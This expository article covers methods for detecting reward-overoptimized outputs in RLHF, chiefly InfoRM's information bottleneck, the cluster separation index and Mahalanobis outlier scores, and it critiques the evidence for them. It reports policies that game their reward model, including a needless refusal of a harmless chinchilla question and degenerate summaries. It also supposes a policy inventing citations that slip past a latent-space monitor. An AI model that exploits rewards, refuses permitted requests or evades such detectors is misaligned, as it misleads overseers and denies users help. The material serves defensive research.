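# Detecting reward-overoptimized outputs from the internals of reward models and policies

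## What overoptimized outputs are and where their traces can be read

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) fits a language model to people's preferences. Developers collect human judgments of the model's answers, train a reward model to predict those judgments as a numerical score, and then train the language model to write answers that score well. Reward overoptimization, which many papers call reward hacking, occurs when scores keep rising after the answers have stopped improving. An overoptimized output is one that scores high but that people would not judge good.

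In an example from the appendix of *InfoRM* (Miao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a user who is thinking of getting a pet chinchilla asks for information about the animals. A 7-billion-parameter language model, trained by RLHF with an ordinary reward model, refuses, although the question has nothing to do with harm. Its reply cites human dignity and the rule of law, declines to support harmful or illegal behavior, and repeatedly tells the user to reach out for help and additional resources. A question about the value of imported Japanese and Korean cars drew almost the same refusal, so the problem is general rather than a misreading of one prompt. Before reinforcement learning, the model had described the chinchilla's habits and diet adequately, though it gave the whole description twice.

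### The three stages of training

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, set out the procedure that most later work follows. It begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which hired labelers write good answers to prompts and a pretrained language model learns to imitate them. Most of the detection methods use the resulting SFT model's outputs as their reference for ordinary answers.

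Next comes the reward model. Labelers rank between four and nine answers to the same prompt, and each ranking breaks down into pairs with a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$. The reward model is a copy of the SFT model whose last layer, the one that predicts words, gives way to a layer that produces a single number $r(x,y)$ for a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$. The Bradley–Terry model, a 1952 statistical model of paired comparisons, turns two such numbers into a probability that people prefer one answer:

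$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two points gives 88%. Training minimizes the Bradley–Terry loss over the labelers' comparisons:

$$L = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

The loss is large when the rejected answer outscores the preferred one. Only differences between scores enter the formula, so adding ten points to every answer would change nothing. The score therefore has no natural zero, and no fixed level at which it becomes suspicious. It is also a rough guide. The reward models of Ouyang and colleagues predicted the choices of the labelers they had learned from 72.4% of the time, and those of other labelers 69.6% of the time. (The labelers agreed with each other about 73% of the time, so there was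 not much more to be had.)

In the last stage, policy optimization, the language model becomes the policy: it starts as a copy of the SFT model, writes answers to new prompts, and receives the reward model's score for each. A reinforcement learning algorithm, usually proximal policy optimization (PPO), then makes high-scoring answers more probable. No person needs to read these answers. Developers usually subtract a penalty from the score, so that the quantity the policy maximizes is

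$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi^{\mathrm{SFT}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the policy gives to the answer, and $\pi^{\mathrm{SFT}}(y \mid x)$ is the probability under the SFT model. The penalty grows as the policy makes an answer more likely than it was under the SFT model. The average of the logarithm over the policy's own answers is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) gives two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer, and it keeps the answers close to those the reward model was trained on.

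Optimizing against the same reward model with a KL penalty produced a normal reply about temperature, diet and cage size instead of the chinchilla refusal.

### The score rises while quality falls

Stiennon and colleagues trained policies to summarize Reddit posts under KL penalties of different strengths, and asked labelers to compare the results with summaries written by people. Light optimization improved the summaries. Under heavier optimization, the labelers' preferences diverged from the reward model's predictions and eventually became anti-correlated with them. A post about a broken fridge was summarized as "landlord stubbornly postponees gettin fridge repair", followed by a run of question marks and a plea for help, and many other posts received the same template. These summaries still convey the rough gist of the original posts, but they look nothing like the polite, fluent refusal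 about chinchillas, so a filter for one surface pattern would miss the other.

Human comparisons are expensive, and tracing the whole curve takes a great many. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) therefore replaced the human labelers with a fixed reward model of 6 billion parameters. Its score, the gold reward, stands for true quality. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. The score from a smaller model is the proxy reward, which the policy is trained to maximize. As the policy optimized the proxy reward, gold reward first rose and then fell, while proxy reward kept climbing. Larger proxy models and more data gave better gold scores.

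More data helps only slowly, though. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) used a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and up to 300,000 comparisons. The best gold reward they could reach grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. They picked high-scoring answers from a large pool instead of training a policy, so the result applies to reinforcement learning only by analogy.

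The KL penalty limits overoptimization but doesn't show where it occurs. In the experiments of Gao and colleagues, the penalty acted like early stopping: gold reward depended on how far the policy had moved, whatever the penalty. They warn that this finding may depend on the training settings. They also point out that a policy can change a lot in ways that affect neither the proxy nor the gold reward, while a small, targeted change could alter its behavior substantially and add little KL. A strong penalty can also make the policy worse. In a simulation with 25% of the preference labels deliberately wrong, Miao and colleagues found that raising the penalty coefficient $\beta$ above 0.001 clearly reduced the quality of the final policy.

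### Why the score cannot expose its own errors

The proxy reward rises both before and after the gold reward peaks, so its curve does not show when the gold reward starts to fall. Similarly, within a single batch of outputs, a very high proxy score may belong to an excellent answer or an overoptimized one, so a rule that flagged the highest scores would reject both.

Gao and colleagues work through the simplest case, in which the proxy reward equals the gold reward plus independent random noise. Choosing outputs with a high proxy reward then partly means choosing lucky noise. If the noise varies as much as true quality does and both follow a normal distribution, outputs scored two points above the mean are, on average, only one point better than the mean. Discounting high scores would correct for this. But under this model gold reward still rises with proxy reward, only more slowly, so something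 besides independent noise must cause the decline in gold reward that the experiments show.

Miao and colleagues attribute much of overoptimization to spurious features, which correlated with the labelers' choices in the training data but weren't what the labelers cared about. Length is a familiar example. When labelers improved a summary by making it shorter, the larger reward model of Stiennon and colleagues scored the improved version higher 62.6% of the time, while people preferred it 76.4% of the time. Reinforcement learning will keep amplifying such a feature as long as doing so raises the reward. The chinchilla refusal may have a similar origin, since the preference data behind it included many comparisons about harmlessness, where the cautious answer is often the better one.

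Gold reward would show whether an output is overoptimized, but it is available only in simulations. A developer with a reliable and cheap measure of true quality would train on it. Having people read every output defeats the purpose of a reward model, and even the training comparisons for the summarization work took labelers thousands of hours. For experiments on real preference data, Miao and colleagues used OpenAI's language model GPT-4 to judge whether an output was overoptimized, based on a list of common symptoms: excessive caution, straying from what the user wanted, and long stretches of repetitive or meaningless text. Their later papers do the same. This is a reasonable stopgap, but the labels include GPT-4's mistakes and may miss kinds of overoptimization that aren't on the list.

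### Three places to look inside the models

A language model processes text in layers. For each token (a word or a piece of one), each layer passes a long list of numbers, called the hidden state, to the next layer. Hidden states are part of the network's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. A reward model summarizes the whole prompt and answer in one vector, the latent representation, and computes a single score from it. Two answers can be far apart in the latent space and still receive the same score, so the model's activations may contain evidence that is missing from the score.

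Collecting this evidence also takes little extra computation, because the reward model already processes every output to score it and the policy produces activations as it writes. Once a detector is in place, people don't have to label each new output, though they or a trusted judge still have to check that the detector works. *IR$^3$* (2026), a paper on recovering the reward function that a trained model has in effect followed, describes most earlier work as treating reward hacking as a black box to suppress with constraints or better reward models.

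Overoptimized outputs can leave traces in the reward model's latent space. Miao and colleagues found that in InfoRM, their reward model trained to discard information that does not help predict preferences, overoptimized outputs tend to be outliers, lying far from most of the SFT model's outputs. The link was weak in ordinary reward models, so this signal can't be relied on in every reward model.

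Other researchers look for traces in the policy's activations. In *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF*, Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) define energy loss, a simple measure of how hidden states change across the final layer. They report that it grows during reinforcement learning, and most in overoptimized outputs. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) describes a classifier that reads the policy's activations token by token and combines them into one estimate for the whole answer.

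Uncertainty in the reward is the remaining source of evidence. An ensemble, as in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), uses several reward models to score the same output, and wide disagreement among them suggests that the score is unreliable.

Good training changes the policy too, so an output that has improved without being overoptimized will still differ somewhat from what the SFT model would have written. A useful detector has to distinguish this kind of change from overoptimization. Flagging a helpful, detailed answer about chinchillas would be a false positive, and letting the refusal through would be a missed case. Lowering the threshold for a flag catches more bad outputs but also produces more false positives.

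### Flagging an output and raising an alarm about a run

Some methods detect overoptimization in a single output, and others detect it in a training run as a whole. When a method flags one output, the developer can lower that output's reward or drop it from the training batch. When a method flags the run, the developer has reason to stop training, go back to an earlier version of the policy, or change a setting such as $\beta$.

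*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) posed the run-level problem early on, in simulations of traffic and of an epidemic. Given a trusted policy with moderate performance, a detector has to decide whether another policy has gone wrong, without access to the true reward and with few false positives. It judges the policy as a whole, so it does not identify which actions were bad. The task may be hard because a policy's behavior can change abruptly with network size. In one traffic simulation, larger policy networks learned to hold a car on the on-ramp forever, which raised the average speed on the highway but lengthened the average commute. This behavior appeared abruptly at a certain network size and was hard to predict from smaller networks.

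The same measurement can be used to flag individual outputs and to monitor a training run. In *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) flag an output when fewer than 1% of SFT outputs should lie as far out in the latent space, and they track the share of outputs flagged during the run. If their statistical assumptions hold, around 10 outputs in a batch of 1,000 would be flagged even if the policy had not changed, so 12 flags would be weak evidence of overoptimization and 300 would be strong evidence. Individual flags are less reliable. If 10 outputs in the batch are overoptimized and the detector flags all of them along with 10 harmless ones, half of its flags are wrong.

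Other scores apply only to a training run as a whole. *InfoRM* computes an index by grouping a batch of outputs into clusters and measuring how far the clusters lie from the SFT outputs. In one run with an ordinary reward model, the index jumped between training steps 600 and 700 and stayed high afterwards. Miao and colleagues acknowledge that such monitoring lags somewhat behind training, because the policy must first generate answers to a set of test prompts.

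## Training a reward model whose latent space separates bad outputs

The Bradley–Terry loss depends only on the final score, so a reward model's latent representation can encode an answer's topic, language, layout and length as well as its quality. An output may then lie far from the SFT model's outputs just because its topic is unusual, which makes distance a poor sign of overoptimization. InfoRM's training objective penalizes this extra information.

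### What the objective rewards and penalizes

The method builds on the information bottleneck, which Naftali Tishby and colleagues introduced in 2000. It uses mutual information, written $I(A;B)$, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. It is zero when the two are independent, and one bit when $B$ is a fair coin flip and $A$ determines its outcome.

In InfoRM, $X$ is the text that the reward model reads, $Y$ is the labelers' choice between two answers, and $S$ is the latent representation. Miao and colleagues train the reward model to maximize

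$$I(S;Y) - \beta\, I(X;S \mid Y)$$

The quantity $I(S;Y)$ measures how well the latent representation predicts which answer people preferred. A choice between two answers contains at most one bit, so this term can never exceed one bit. The quantity $I(X;S \mid Y)$ measures how much the latent representation still reveals about the text to someone who already knows which answer won. If $S$ records that an answer mentions chinchillas, $I(X;S \mid Y)$ goes up, while $I(S;Y)$ gains nothing unless the mention helps to predict the winner. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the price of the extra information. (It has nothing to do with the KL penalty coefficient in policy optimization, which goes by the same letter.)

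### From the objective to a trainable loss

Nobody can compute these quantities directly, because they depend on the distribution of all possible texts. Miao and colleagues therefore maximize a lower bound on the objective, using inequalities from a 2016 paper by Alemi and colleagues on the variational information bottleneck.

The derivation first replaces $I(X;S \mid Y)$ with the larger $I(X;S)$, which makes the penalty stricter. The latent representation $S$ depends on the labelers' choice $Y$ only through the text $X$, so $I(X;S \mid Y) = I(X;S) - I(S;Y)$, and the replacement increases the penalty by $\beta I(S;Y)$. Since $I(S;Y)$ is at most one bit, the increase is at most a tenth of a bit when $\beta = 0.1$.

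Next, a prediction takes the place of $I(S;Y)$. For any rule $q(y \mid s)$ that guesses the preferred answer from the latent representation,

$$I(S;Y) \ge \mathbb{E}[\log q(y \mid s)] + H(Y)$$

where $H(Y)$, the entropy of the labels, is a constant that training can ignore. If $q$ is the Bradley–Terry model, maximizing the right-hand side amounts to minimizing the usual reward-model loss.

That leaves $I(X;S)$. It equals the average KL divergence between the latent distribution for one text, $p(s \mid x)$, and the latent distribution over all texts, which is again out of reach. Putting any fixed distribution in place of the latter can only increase the average, so the result is an upper bound on the penalty. Miao and colleagues use the standard normal distribution $\mathcal{N}(0,I)$, which has mean zero and variance one in every dimension. For each comparison between a preferred answer $x^w$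 and a rejected answer $x^l$ (each together with its prompt), training then maximizes

$$\log \sigma\big(g(s^w) - g(s^l)\big) - \beta\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p(S \mid x^w)\,\|\,\mathcal{N}(0,I)\big) + \mathrm{KL}\big(p(S \mid x^l)\,\|\,\mathcal{N}(0,I)\big)\Big]$$

This requires few changes to the architecture. A linear layer on top of the language model outputs a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$ for each latent dimension. During training, the latent representation is $s = \mu + \sigma\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is a noise vector drawn once per answer from the standard normal distribution. Because $\epsilon$ doesn't depend on $\mu$ or $\sigma$, the loss can still be differentiated with respect to both. A small neural network $g$, the decoder, then maps $s$ to a reward.

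For normal distributions, the KL penalty for each dimension is $\tfrac{1}{2}(\mu^2 + \sigma^2 - 1 - \ln \sigma^2)$. A dimension that gives the preferred answer a mean of 1 and the rejected answer a mean of −1, with a standard deviation of 0.5 for both, has a penalty of about 0.82 per answer, or 0.16 for the pair after multiplying by $\beta = 0.1$. If the decoder turns the gap into a one-point lead in reward, the Bradley–Terry loss falls from 0.69 to about 0.32. This drop is larger than the penalty, so keeping the dimension lowers the total loss. A dimension that records the topic just as precisely has the same penalty but doesn't reduce the Bradley–Terry loss. Training will push its mean toward 0 and its standard deviation toward 1, where the penalty is zero and the dimension contains only noise.

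### A spurious feature can pass through

The same arithmetic applies to features that predict the labels for the wrong reasons. If labelers tended to choose longer answers, a latent dimension for length also lowers the loss, and the bottleneck has no mechanism for distinguishing length from quality. In *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025) argue that InfoRM's general compression cannot guarantee the removal of a bias, because no term in the objective refers to that bias. Their method adds such a term by training a second network to predict a named attribute, such as length, sycophancy or format, from the reward model's hidden states, while training the reward model to make that attribute hard to predict.

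The drawback is that a developer has to name the bias in advance. The bottleneck doesn't require this, and it seems to weaken the preference for length in practice. On at least a dozen datasets, Miao and colleagues found that policies trained against InfoRM wrote much shorter answers than policies trained against a standard reward model. I think both positions are reasonable for someone choosing a reward model, but the objection matters more for detection because a bias that survives in the latent space can still raise the reward.

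If a policy keeps exaggerating a feature that survives in the latent space, its outputs will move beyond the range of the SFT outputs, where a distance measure can still detect them.

### Choosing the dimension and the amount of compression

A developer has to choose the number of latent dimensions and the value of $\beta$. In 2024 Miao and colleagues tried 32, 64 and 128 dimensions and $\beta$ values of 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1. The reward model with 128 dimensions and $\beta = 0.1$ produced the best policy. For the 2025 extension, they tried 128 and 256 dimensions with the same values of $\beta$, and again chose 0.1. They trained each reward model for one pass over the data to avoid overfitting.

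Too little compression lets irrelevant information through. In the 2025 experiments on Llama2-7B, $\beta$ values below 0.1 led to a sharp rise in outlying outputs late in reinforcement learning, while values of 0.1 and above prevented it. Too much compression also destroys useful information. In the worked example, raising $\beta$ to 1 would increase the penalty on the quality dimension to 1.64, far more than the 0.37 by which that dimension lowers the rest of the loss, so training would blur the feature that the reward should depend on. Miao and colleagues chose 0.1 over larger values for this reason.

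### Effects on the reward itself

A latent space is of little use for detection if its reward model is worse than an ordinary one. Miao and colleagues first tested InfoRM in a simulation with a known gold reward. The policy was a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model, the proxy reward models had 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, and a reward model built on Vicuna-7B supplied the gold reward. The SFT model generated two answers to each of 20,000 instructions, and the gold model ranked them. The researchers then reversed 25% of the rankings to imitate disagreement among labelers. They also ran the simulation without these reversals.

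Training a policy against the standard reward model led to overoptimization, and randomly reversing some of the preference labels made it much worse. With InfoRM, gold and proxy reward both kept rising, with or without the reversed labels. A plausible reason is that a large network can memorize individual reversed labels, but no general feature of the answers predicts them, so memorizing them takes extra information, which InfoRM penalizes. InfoRM also resisted overoptimization better than the standard model when the policy trained on instructions from Flan, a dataset not used to train the reward model.

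In the 2025 experiments, Miao and colleagues trained a standard reward model and an InfoRM on each of four base models, using Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. They then measured how often each reward model picked the answer that people preferred, or the correct one. The first two columns below show results on data from the same source as the training data, and the other four show results on different benchmarks.

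| Base model | Helpful | Harmless | RewardBench | RM-Bench | TruthfulQA | HelpSteer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 73.6 → 73.7 | 72.3 → 72.7 | 64.9 → 68.7 | 62.1 → 63.3 | 40.6 → 46.9 | 57.6 → 60.2 |
| Llama3-8B | 73.4 → 73.6 | 70.3 → 72.8 | 68.9 → 71.2 | 61.1 → 61.5 | 44.0 → 45.3 | 59.8 → 62.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 73.7 → 73.6 | 73.6 → 73.4 | 70.0 → 72.1 | 61.8 → 62.2 | 47.9 → 50.4 | 60.3 → 61.1 |
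| Qwen2.5-7B | 74.7 → 74.4 | 73.6 → 73.2 | 77.3 → 78.5 | 65.6 → 66.2 | 53.9 → 54.5 | 59.7 → 62.3 |

*Accuracy in percent, standard reward model → InfoRM.*

On data like its training data, the bottleneck barely changes the reward model's accuracy. Accuracy fell slightly for Mistral and Qwen, and the only gain above half a point was Llama3-8B's on harmlessness. On the other benchmarks, InfoRM scored higher in all 16 cases, by 0.4 to 6.2 points. Many of these gains are small, and Miao and colleagues don't report the spread across repeated runs, so the consistent direction is better evidence than any single figure. They also derive a bound on the gap between training error and error on new comparisons, which shrinks as $I(X;S)$ falls. But the bound covers new comparisons from the same distribution, where accuracy hardly changed.

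### An independent test

*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared InfoRM with its own reward model, CausalRM, using InfoRM's recommended settings of 128 dimensions and $\beta = 0.1$ and averaging over three runs. For dialogue, with Qwen2.5-7B trained on the same Anthropic comparisons, InfoRM reached 70.8% accuracy and a standard reward model reached 70.6%. On four outside benchmarks, InfoRM averaged 59.8% and the standard model 59.7%, so InfoRM's general advantage on unfamiliar data did not reappear. InfoRM scored 3.4 points higher than the standard model on TruthfulQA but 3.8 points lower on SHP, a collection of preferences from Reddit.

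InfoRM lost less accuracy than a standard reward model when the researchers planted a spurious feature in the training data. They put the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" in front of 80% of the preferred answers and 20% of the rejected ones. At test time the phrase appeared equally often in both. Compared with training on clean data, accuracy fell by 11.4 points for the standard reward model and by 4.0 for InfoRM. The bottleneck thus reduced but did not eliminate reliance on a feature that predicted the training labels, as one would expect from Li and colleagues' objection.

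InfoRM did badly on mathematics. Before reinforcement learning, the policy answered 66.9% of problems from two standard test sets correctly. Accuracy rose to 67.8% after training against a standard reward model but fell to 48.0% after training against InfoRM. InfoRM's score and the true accuracy diverged sharply during the run, which is a clear sign of overoptimization. Yang and colleagues traced much of the collapse to solutions that broke off early or left out the final answer in the required format. They were testing InfoRM as a competitor to their own method, CausalRM, and used settings that Miao and colleagues had chosen for dialogue. CausalRM's KL coefficient was 0.001, a hundred times smaller than InfoRM's, and a weaker bottleneck might have prevented InfoRM's collapse too. Still, a developer who applies InfoRM to a new kind of task cannot assume that the default settings will work.

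### Are overoptimized outputs outliers?

InfoRM can be used to test for overoptimized outputs, whichever reward model the policy trained against. It encodes outputs from the policy and the SFT model, and researchers can then check whether the overoptimized ones lie apart from the rest in its latent space.

In 2024, Miao and colleagues plotted the latent representations of outputs for 16 datasets, which range from general instructions to trivia and questions with false premises. They used t-SNE, an algorithm that places high-dimensional points on a flat map and tries to keep close neighbors together. Most of the outputs that GPT-4 had judged overoptimized lay well outside the cloud of SFT outputs. This pattern held for three sizes of latent space and three values of $\beta$, and in 2025 they found it again across four base models and 15 datasets. Normal outputs from the trained models mostly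 stayed with the SFT outputs, which counts against the simplest alternative explanation, that any change from training produces outliers.

The plots are weaker evidence than their number suggests. A t-SNE map preserves neighborhoods, but the width of a gap between two groups is weak evidence of their true distance. Reading a plot by eye also doesn't show how many normal outputs are among the outliers. And overoptimized outputs from one run may resemble each other, as the refusals about chinchillas and cars did, so a thousand points may amount to only a few independent examples.

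Measuring distances in the original latent space addresses the distortion. In the 2025 experiments, Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for how much the SFT outputs vary in each direction, separated the overoptimized outputs from the others. Miao and colleagues compared it with straight-line and cosine distance on Llama2-7B and the AlpacaFarm instructions. The groups overlapped heavily in straight-line distance, and nearly all cosine distances were close to zero. The overoptimized outputs have therefore moved in directions in which SFT outputs barely vary, without moving especially far in absolute terms. For their batch score, Miao and colleagues also apply a mapping that preserves local structure and makes overoptimized outputs easier to distinguish, so the bottleneck may not explain all of the separation.

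There is much less evidence for the comparison with standard reward models, which each paper supports with a single pair of plots. In the standard model's latent space, the outputs are more spread out, and some groups of outliers are not overoptimized. The plots don't rule out that Mahalanobis distance or another measure could still detect overoptimized outputs there.

### Why a bottleneck might help, and what it might hide

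Miao and colleagues attribute the difference to the information the bottleneck removes. Once the latent space contains mainly information relevant to people's preferences, ordinary answers lie close together, and an answer that departs from those preferences stands out. The KL penalty in the loss pulls the training answers toward the center of the space, but nothing in the loss constrains an answer unlike any of them. A refusal far more cautious than the training examples could therefore land far from the center, along whatever direction represents caution. In a standard latent space, differences in topic and wording might hide the same shift.

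The small number of dimensions may also matter. Mahalanobis distance requires estimating how every pair of dimensions varies together, which takes 8,256 numbers for 128 dimensions and about 8.4 million for the 4,096-dimensional hidden state of Llama2-7B. A few thousand SFT outputs are far too few to estimate 8.4 million numbers reliably. The outliers also persisted when Miao and colleagues varied $\beta$, so it is unclear how much the effect depends on the strength of the KL penalty. A standard reward model with a 128-dimensional layer and no KL penalty would be a useful control.

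Compression can also remove information needed to detect bad outputs. The encoder learns what to keep from past comparisons. If none of them contained invented citations, whether a citation is real would not have helped predict labelers' choices, and training would favor discarding that information. If a policy later learned to invent sources because answers with citations score well, its outputs could land among good, well-sourced answers, and no distance computed from the latent representation could separate them. A standard reward model has a messier latent space but is more likely to have kept some trace of the difference.

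The collapse in mathematics might be an example. If nearly all the solutions in the training data were complete, completeness would not have helped predict the labels, and InfoRM could have discarded that information. Yang and colleagues did not test this explanation, and their main experiments do not examine whether the unfinished solutions were outliers. The evidence on outliers therefore comes mainly from the group that designed InfoRM.

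### Other structured latent spaces

CausalRM keeps the information that a bottleneck would discard. It splits the latent representation into a 128-dimensional part, which alone determines the reward, and a 512-dimensional part for everything else. A decoder has to reconstruct the original hidden state from both parts, so the second part can hold information that the first leaves out. A second reward predictor is trained to predict the preferred answer from the larger part, while the encoder is trained to make that prediction fail. With this design, Yang and colleagues reached 72.3% accuracy on dialogue, 1.5 points above InfoRM, and their policy solved 74.0% of the mathematics problems on which the InfoRM policy had collapsed.

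Several other reward models from 2026 also structure the latent space. *VRM* (2026) infers a set of weights for objectives such as safety, along with a smaller set of semantic features, and computes the reward from both. Safety should get a larger weight when a prompt invites a harmful answer. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) builds the reward from non-negative latent factors and represents uncertainty about them. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) addresses cases where changing an answer without altering its meaning reverses the reward model's preference. It finds and reduces these cases with sparse autoencoders, networks that re-express a hidden state as a small number of active features.

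These designs are mainly meant to make the reward more reliable, which does not guarantee that overoptimized outputs will be outliers, so each latent space would need its own test. With CausalRM, a monitor could measure distances in the 128 latent dimensions that determine the reward and also in the other 512. An invented citation that had no effect on the 128 dimensions might still be detectable in the other 512.

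## Scoring how far outputs have moved from the reference model

To measure how far a policy has moved, a developer runs the current policy and the SFT model on the same prompts. InfoRM then encodes each prompt-answer pair as one vector. The Cluster Separation Index (CSI), which Miao and colleagues introduced in 2024, groups the policy's outputs and sums the distances from the groups to the nearest SFT outputs. In 2025, Miao and colleagues added the Mahalanobis Outlier Probability (MOP), the share of the policy's outputs that lie improbably far from the SFT outputs as a whole.

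### The Cluster Separation Index

CSI uses DBSCAN, a 1996 clustering algorithm that groups points in dense regions. DBSCAN has two main settings, a radius and a minimum count. A point is a core point if at least the minimum number of points, including itself, lie within the radius. Core points within one radius of each other join the same cluster, along with any other points within that distance of them. The remaining points count as noise. The user doesn't have to choose the number of clusters in advance, which is useful when nobody knows how many kinds of bad output a policy will produce.

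The calculation has four steps:

1. Run DBSCAN on the policy's outputs in the latent space to obtain clusters $C_1, \dots, C_n$.
2. Average the vectors in each cluster to find its centroid $c_i$.
3. Find the SFT output closest to $c_i$, and record the straight-line distance $d_i$ between them.
4. Multiply each distance by the number of outputs in the cluster, and add up the results.

In symbols, with $S$ for the set of SFT outputs,

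$$\mathrm{CSI} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} |C_i|\, d_i, \qquad d_i = \min_{s \in S} \lVert c_i - s \rVert$$

CSI alone doesn't show whether a few outputs have moved a long way or all of them have moved a little. Suppose that 1,000 outputs form two clusters, one of 900 outputs with a centroid 0.2 from the nearest SFT output and one of 100 outputs with a centroid 8 away. CSI is then 900 × 0.2 + 100 × 8 = 980, and the 100 distant outputs contribute 800 of that. A single cluster of 1,000 outputs at a distance of 0.98 would also score 980.

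The jump in CSI between steps 600 and 700 occurred while Miao and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter policy against a standard reward model and tested it on prompts from Anthropic-Helpful, the helpfulness part of Anthropic's preference data. When InfoRM supplied the reward, CSI stayed much lower throughout. On all 16 datasets tested, sudden changes in CSI coincided with the appearance of outliers in plots of the latent space. Some of this agreement is expected because the plots and CSI use the same vectors. The agreement shows that CSI responds to outliers, but the evidence linking outliers to overoptimization still depends on GPT-4's labels.

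### Weaknesses in the CSI calculation

The score is a sum, so it grows with batch size. Doubling the batch to 2,000 outputs in the same proportions would raise the example's score from 980 to 1,960. Dividing by the number of outputs gives 0.98 in both cases, which makes batches of different sizes comparable. The number of SFT outputs also affects the score, because a larger reference set is more likely to contain an output near any given centroid.

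A single unusual SFT output can greatly reduce a whole cluster's contribution to the score. If one lay 0.5 from the centroid of the 100 distant outputs, their contribution would fall from 800 to 50, and the total from 980 to 230. This could easily happen in practice. An SFT model may occasionally refuse a harmless question, and if reinforcement learning made such refusals common, the original refusal would be the SFT output nearest to the new cluster. Using the distance to the tenth-nearest SFT output, for example, would make the score less dependent on one answer.

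DBSCAN's noise points cause another problem. The published pseudocode follows the syntax of the Python library scikit-learn and loops over every cluster label. According to scikit-learn's *sklearn.cluster.DBSCAN* documentation, all noise points receive the label −1, so the loop averages them as if they formed one cluster. For example, if there are 60 isolated outliers, each 8 away from the nearest SFT output, with half on each side of the SFT outputs, their average falls in the middle, perhaps 0.2 from an SFT output. Together they then add 12 to the score instead of 480. Treating each noise point as its own cluster would fix this.

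The pseudocode also uses DBSCAN's default settings, which in scikit-learn are a radius of 0.5 and a minimum count of five. According to the documentation, the radius is the most important parameter to choose for the data at hand, and 0.5 may be far too small in 128 dimensions. If InfoRM's training noise stays on and has a standard deviation of 1 in every dimension, two encodings of the same answer will typically lie 16 apart. DBSCAN would then label nearly every output as noise, and CSI would reduce to the distance between the average output and its nearest SFT neighbor, times the batch size. An implementation should therefore cluster the means $\mu$, without the noise, and use a radius that groups most SFT outputs into a few clusters.

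Even then, an unchanged policy won't score zero, because in many dimensions hardly any points lie near the center of a cloud. If 1,000 SFT outputs followed a standard normal distribution in 128 dimensions, a typical one would lie about 11 units from the center and the closest about 9. The centroid of an unchanged policy's outputs would fall near the center, about 9 units from the nearest SFT output. A second batch of SFT outputs, scored the same way as the policy's, would provide a baseline.

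### Mahalanobis distance

A straight-line distance of 3 means the same in every direction, although SFT outputs may vary a lot in one direction and hardly at all in another. The statistician P. C. Mahalanobis proposed a distance in 1936 that takes this into account. For an output with latent representation $s$, its square is

$$D^2 = (s-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (s-\mu)$$

Here $\mu$ is the mean of the SFT outputs' vectors (not the mean that InfoRM computes for a single answer). The covariance matrix $\Sigma$ records how much the SFT vectors vary in each dimension and how the dimensions vary together.

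In two uncorrelated dimensions with mean zero and variances 4 and 0.25, the points (3, 0) and (0, 3) both lie 3 units from the mean. Their squared Mahalanobis distances are 9/4 = 2.25 and 9/0.25 = 36, so the first point is 1.5 standard deviations from the mean and the second is 6.

In Miao and colleagues' comparison of distance measures, the overoptimized outputs behaved like the point (0, 3), which stands out only in Mahalanobis distance. Cosine distance failed because it depends only on the angle between two vectors, measured from the origin, and that angle was tiny for nearly every output. This suggests that the vectors share a large common component and that answers differ by small deviations from it. Mahalanobis distance removes this component by subtracting the mean. The evidence comes from histograms for one model and one set of prompts, but the difference between the measures is large.

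The result also counts against CSI, which uses straight-line distance. Whitening the vectors first would address this. Whitening transforms all the vectors so that the SFT outputs have variance 1 in every direction, which makes straight-line distance from the mean equal to Mahalanobis distance.

### Experience with image classifiers

Mahalanobis distance became popular for neural networks through work on images. *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2018) used it to recognize images unlike those a classifier had trained on. In one test, with the threshold set so that 95% of ordinary images passed, the method caught 90.9% of images from another dataset, compared with 45.6% for the previous best method.

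That success doesn't carry over directly to MOP, which uses the plain distance in a single layer. The full method combined distances from several layers and slightly altered each image before measuring them. In another test, on a network trained on CIFAR-10 images, the plain distance in the final features caught only 54.5% of unfamiliar images, while the earlier method caught 86.6%. Adding the other layers raised the 54.5% to 91.5%, and also altering the images raised it to 96.4%.

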